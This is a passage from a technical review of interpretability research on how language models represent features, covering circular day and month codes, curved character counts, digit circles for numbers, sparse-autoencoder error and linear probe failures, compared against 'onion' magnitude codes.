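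*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends this to texts that describe several entities (people or things) with several attributes each. It labels each attribute with two numbers, one for its entity and one for its type of relation, both counted in order of first appearance. Using linear probes, it found a low-dimensional subspace in which attributes formed a grid, arranged by entity along one direction and by relation along another.

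Linear probes and a search for the main direction of variation would miss a magnitude code such as an onion representation. These studies found a linear code, and the model clearly used it in the boxes experiment, which leaves less for a magnitude code to explain. The tasks also put little pressure on a transformer to develop one, since each box and each attribute has its own token position.

### Days and months on circles

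In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that need more than one dimension. Their definition excludes any feature that splits into independent parts, as latitude and longitude would, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog would, because such a feature is only a group of simpler ones.

Engels and colleagues searched using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An autoencoder that has to reproduce points on a circle with very few active latents will learn many latents spaced around the circle, and neighboring ones will point in similar directions. They therefore grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes these reconstructions formed. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year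 lay on circles in calendar order. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century did too. They also report interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicating that these models use the circles to answer questions such as what day comes a given number of days after another.

A weighted sum can still pick out any one day. If the seven days sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, a weighted sum that points toward Monday returns 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Monday. In real models the radius varies, which Engels and colleagues describe as an "intensity" that turns the circle into a cone. A Monday at 60% intensity would score slightly lower than a Tuesday at full intensity, so a fixed threshold would fail. Comparing seven weighted sums, one pointing toward each day, would still identify the right day at any intensity.

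The search could not have found an onion, because latents for different tokens in an onion point in unrelated directions and each would end up in its own group. A group with one latent has no shape to inspect, and the different scales at which a token is stored would look like ordinary variation in how strongly the latent activates.

### A character count on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe on the residual stream predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, which corresponds to a typical error of about five characters for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150. A classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts also had a typical error of five.

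Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count and found that the averages form a twisting curve, although the probe's success suggests that the count is an amount along one direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of the curve's variation. When they replaced the part of a vector in these six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

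They explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions, while putting all the counts along a single direction would leave neighboring ones too close together to tell apart reliably. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps them distinguishable. Here a large transformer saves dimensions by varying a vector's direction rather than its size.

Magnitude has a minor role even here. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, with two or three active at a time. The relative strengths of neighboring features help to locate the count between them. The code is relative in this limited sense, but the components have different directions and together represent a single count.

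If the model had stored the count as the length of a vector in a fixed direction, the 150 averages would have fallen on a straight line and one dimension would have been enough. Because the method could have revealed such a magnitude code, not finding one is good evidence that this model does not use one for the count.

### Why these codes can still count as linear

Chris Olah argued in 2024 that a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear. He required only that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature change its intensity and nothing else. A model can add a point on the circle of days of the week to the rest of the residual stream, and lengthening that vector does not change the day. Gurnee and colleagues, who include Olah, describe an ordinary feature as a ray from the origin and a curved feature as a bundle of such rays, one for each point on the curve.

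Engels and colleagues now accept much of this. They note that debate over an earlier version of their paper led to a distinction between two claims in the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that every feature lies along one dimension, and the second is that an activation vector is a sum of a few features. The circles they found contradict only the first.

The table compares the circles and curves with an onion.

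| Code | What the component holds | What changes if the component gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Day or month on a circle | One day or month | Its intensity |
| Character count on a curve | One count | The model's confidence in the count |
| A token's component in an onion | Every place where the token occurs | The places in the list |

Unlike the onion, the circles and curves therefore meet Olah's requirement about scaling. Finding many more circles in language models would weaken the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but would not make onions more likely.

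### The sizes of numbers

Studies of how models represent numbers often use "magnitude" to mean the size of the number, which a model could encode in any way. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activation vector at its last token, using seven open models with seven to eight billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, the best probes recovered numbers with a median error of 2.3% in artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers.

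The amount along one direction grows with the logarithm of the number. Strictly speaking, this is an absolute magnitude code, because the amount itself encodes the number. But each vector holds only one number, which can be read with a weighted sum, so the code has none of the difficulties of an onion representation.

The evidence for this code has some gaps. A probe trained on ordinary notation did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa, but a probe trained on both did very well on both. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in scientific papers may be encoded in different subspaces, which a single linear probe would miss. They also stress that their probes do not show whether the models use the information. When asked which of two numbers in different notations is larger, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, the seven models were right 50–70% of the time. A linear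 classifier trained on their activations was right at least 93% of the time.

### The digits of numbers

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a different code in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B adds several numbers incorrectly, the answer is usually off by a multiple of 10 or 100, as one would expect if the model handled each digit separately. They trained probes that map an activation vector to a point on a circle, with one circle for each digit and ten places on each.

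The probes got every digit right for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. With the same method in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%, except in base 5, where it was about 70%. Placing all 2,000 numbers on one circle gave less than 1% accuracy.

Levy and Geva also edited the digits in Llama 3 8B. Reflecting a vector through the center of a digit's circle should add 5 to that digit modulo 10, so that 375 becomes 325. The model produced the exact intended number 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time, whereas a linear edit of the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model evidently uses the circles, but as Levy and Geva acknowledge, the low rate of exact successes means it may use other codes too.

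These results are relevant to onions because a number is an ordered list of digits. A direction that stores the value 0.375 holds a 3 at a scale of 0.1, a 7 at 0.01 and a 5 at 0.001. Siegelmann and Sontag stored a stack in one unit this way. A layer would need many thresholds to detect whether the middle digit is 7.

Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so one vector has to hold all three digits. The model represents each digit on its own circle, so each place has its own slot, and the three circles need only six dimensions. Levy and Geva suggest that this protects the number from noise. If the model stored the value on a line, a 1% error would turn 120 into 121, but the same error moves each digit only slightly around its circle.

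This is the closest result in pretrained models to the choice the GRUs faced, and Llama used slots. The comparison is limited because Llama's 4,096 dimensions had room for a thousand numbers even with a separate direction for each. Numbers also appear as digits in the training text, which may favor a code organized by digit regardless of the available space.

There is evidence for both kinds of number code in other models too. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the logarithm of a number explains 55–63% of the variation in the distances between number vectors, while the count of digits explains 8–15%. The paper concludes that digit structure is real but secondary. This is compatible with Levy and Geva's edits, because a component can be a small part of a vector and still determine the answer. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*,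 Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that different families of models learn wave-like number vectors that are nearly equivalent and largely interchangeable.

### What autoencoders fail to reconstruct

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear map from the activation vector predicts only part of the error made by the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders, and called the rest the nonlinear error. New autoencoders were less accurate and learned features that were harder to interpret when trained on the nonlinear error than when trained on the linearly predictable part. Each part raised the language model's prediction loss in proportion to its size.

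*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-9B with autoencoders trained only on clinical text. These had less error than the general-purpose autoencoders, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. Training on one domain evidently captured more of that domain's linear features and left error that no linear map could explain.

An onion would not show up in the remainder, though that might seem a likely place to find nonlinear codes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an autoencoder learns latents for only the four largest tokens in a nine-token onion. If the token vectors are perpendicular, the missing part is the activation vector's component in a fixed subspace. A linear map recovers that component exactly, so the missing tokens would add to the linear error.

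Nonlinear error can also occur without any nonlinear code in the model. The autoencoder's latents switch on only above a threshold, so its output and its error are both nonlinear functions of its input. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* interprets its results in a similar way. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activations than the length of the other parts, which the paper takes as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

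### Relations without a linear map

Researchers have also failed to find a linear form for some facts. Merullo and colleagues found no linear map from companies to chief executives in GPT-J and OLMo, but they looked only for a map from the company's vector in a middle layer to the executive's vector in the last layer. Such relations tend to be rare in the training data. Lee and colleagues classify them as "representation not found", which is more accurate than calling them nonlinear. The rarity of these relations also has no obvious connection to the shortage of dimensions that should produce an onion.

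### The Othello board

A failed linear probe can easily mislead, as the Othello-playing transformer shows. The probes that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 could tell the current player's stones from the opponent's but not black stones from white ones, and simple arithmetic explains why.

Let *m* be 1 if a stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The stone is black when *m* and *p* have the same sign, so the product *mp* is 1 for a black stone and −1 for a white one.

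| Player to move | Owner of the stone | *p* | *m* | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Current player | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Current player | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

No weighted sum of *m* and *p* separates the black rows from the white ones, so a linear probe for color will fail even if the model stores both *m* and *p* linearly.

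The accuracy of the black-and-white probes fits this explanation. Averaged over a whole game, a little over half of the 64 squares hold a stone, so a probe that recognized empty squares and guessed the color of every stone would be right about 73% of the time. That is within the range Lee and colleagues report for these probes.

Gurnee and colleagues had a similar experience with line breaks. They made little progress at first with probes and edits because they were probing for quantities the model did not represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They identified the right quantities only after looking at the dictionary features.

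The repeat task requires the GRUs to output the token in each place, so the task fixes the variables, and the edits confirmed that the networks used them at different scales. A better choice of variables therefore cannot show that the GRUs' storage is linear. In a language model, nobody knows the variables in advance, so a failed probe is a reason to try other variables before concluding that the storage is nonlinear.

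### The evidence in one table

Lee and colleagues collect the published evidence in a table with 18 rows, each giving a type of representation, a model and a feature. Twelve rows report linear representations, such as sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. One is the row for rare relations. The other five report nonlinear representations:

| Representation | Model | Feature |
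|---|---|---|
| Onion | GRU | Token position |
| Circle | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B | Days of the week, months of the year |
| Spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Numbers in two-digit addition |
| Spiral | Llama 3 70B | The periodic table |
| Centroid affinity | DINOv2 (an image model), GPT-2 Large | Handwritten digits, the word "an" |

The only onion in the table is the one Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks. The other four rows include pretrained language models, but none describes a code that uses scale to separate items along the same direction. The spirals here are the paths that a single number or chemical element follows as its value changes. In the phoneme study, the spiral instead comes from a vector that shrinks and turns with its place in a list.

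The table is not a complete survey. Lee and colleagues included only work that presents itself as being about the linear representation hypothesis, and the toy transformer in *Order by Scale* is missing. They also observe that the nonlinear cases come most often from a model's last layer. The table lists no failed searches for a magnitude code, so it does not show how many people have looked for one.
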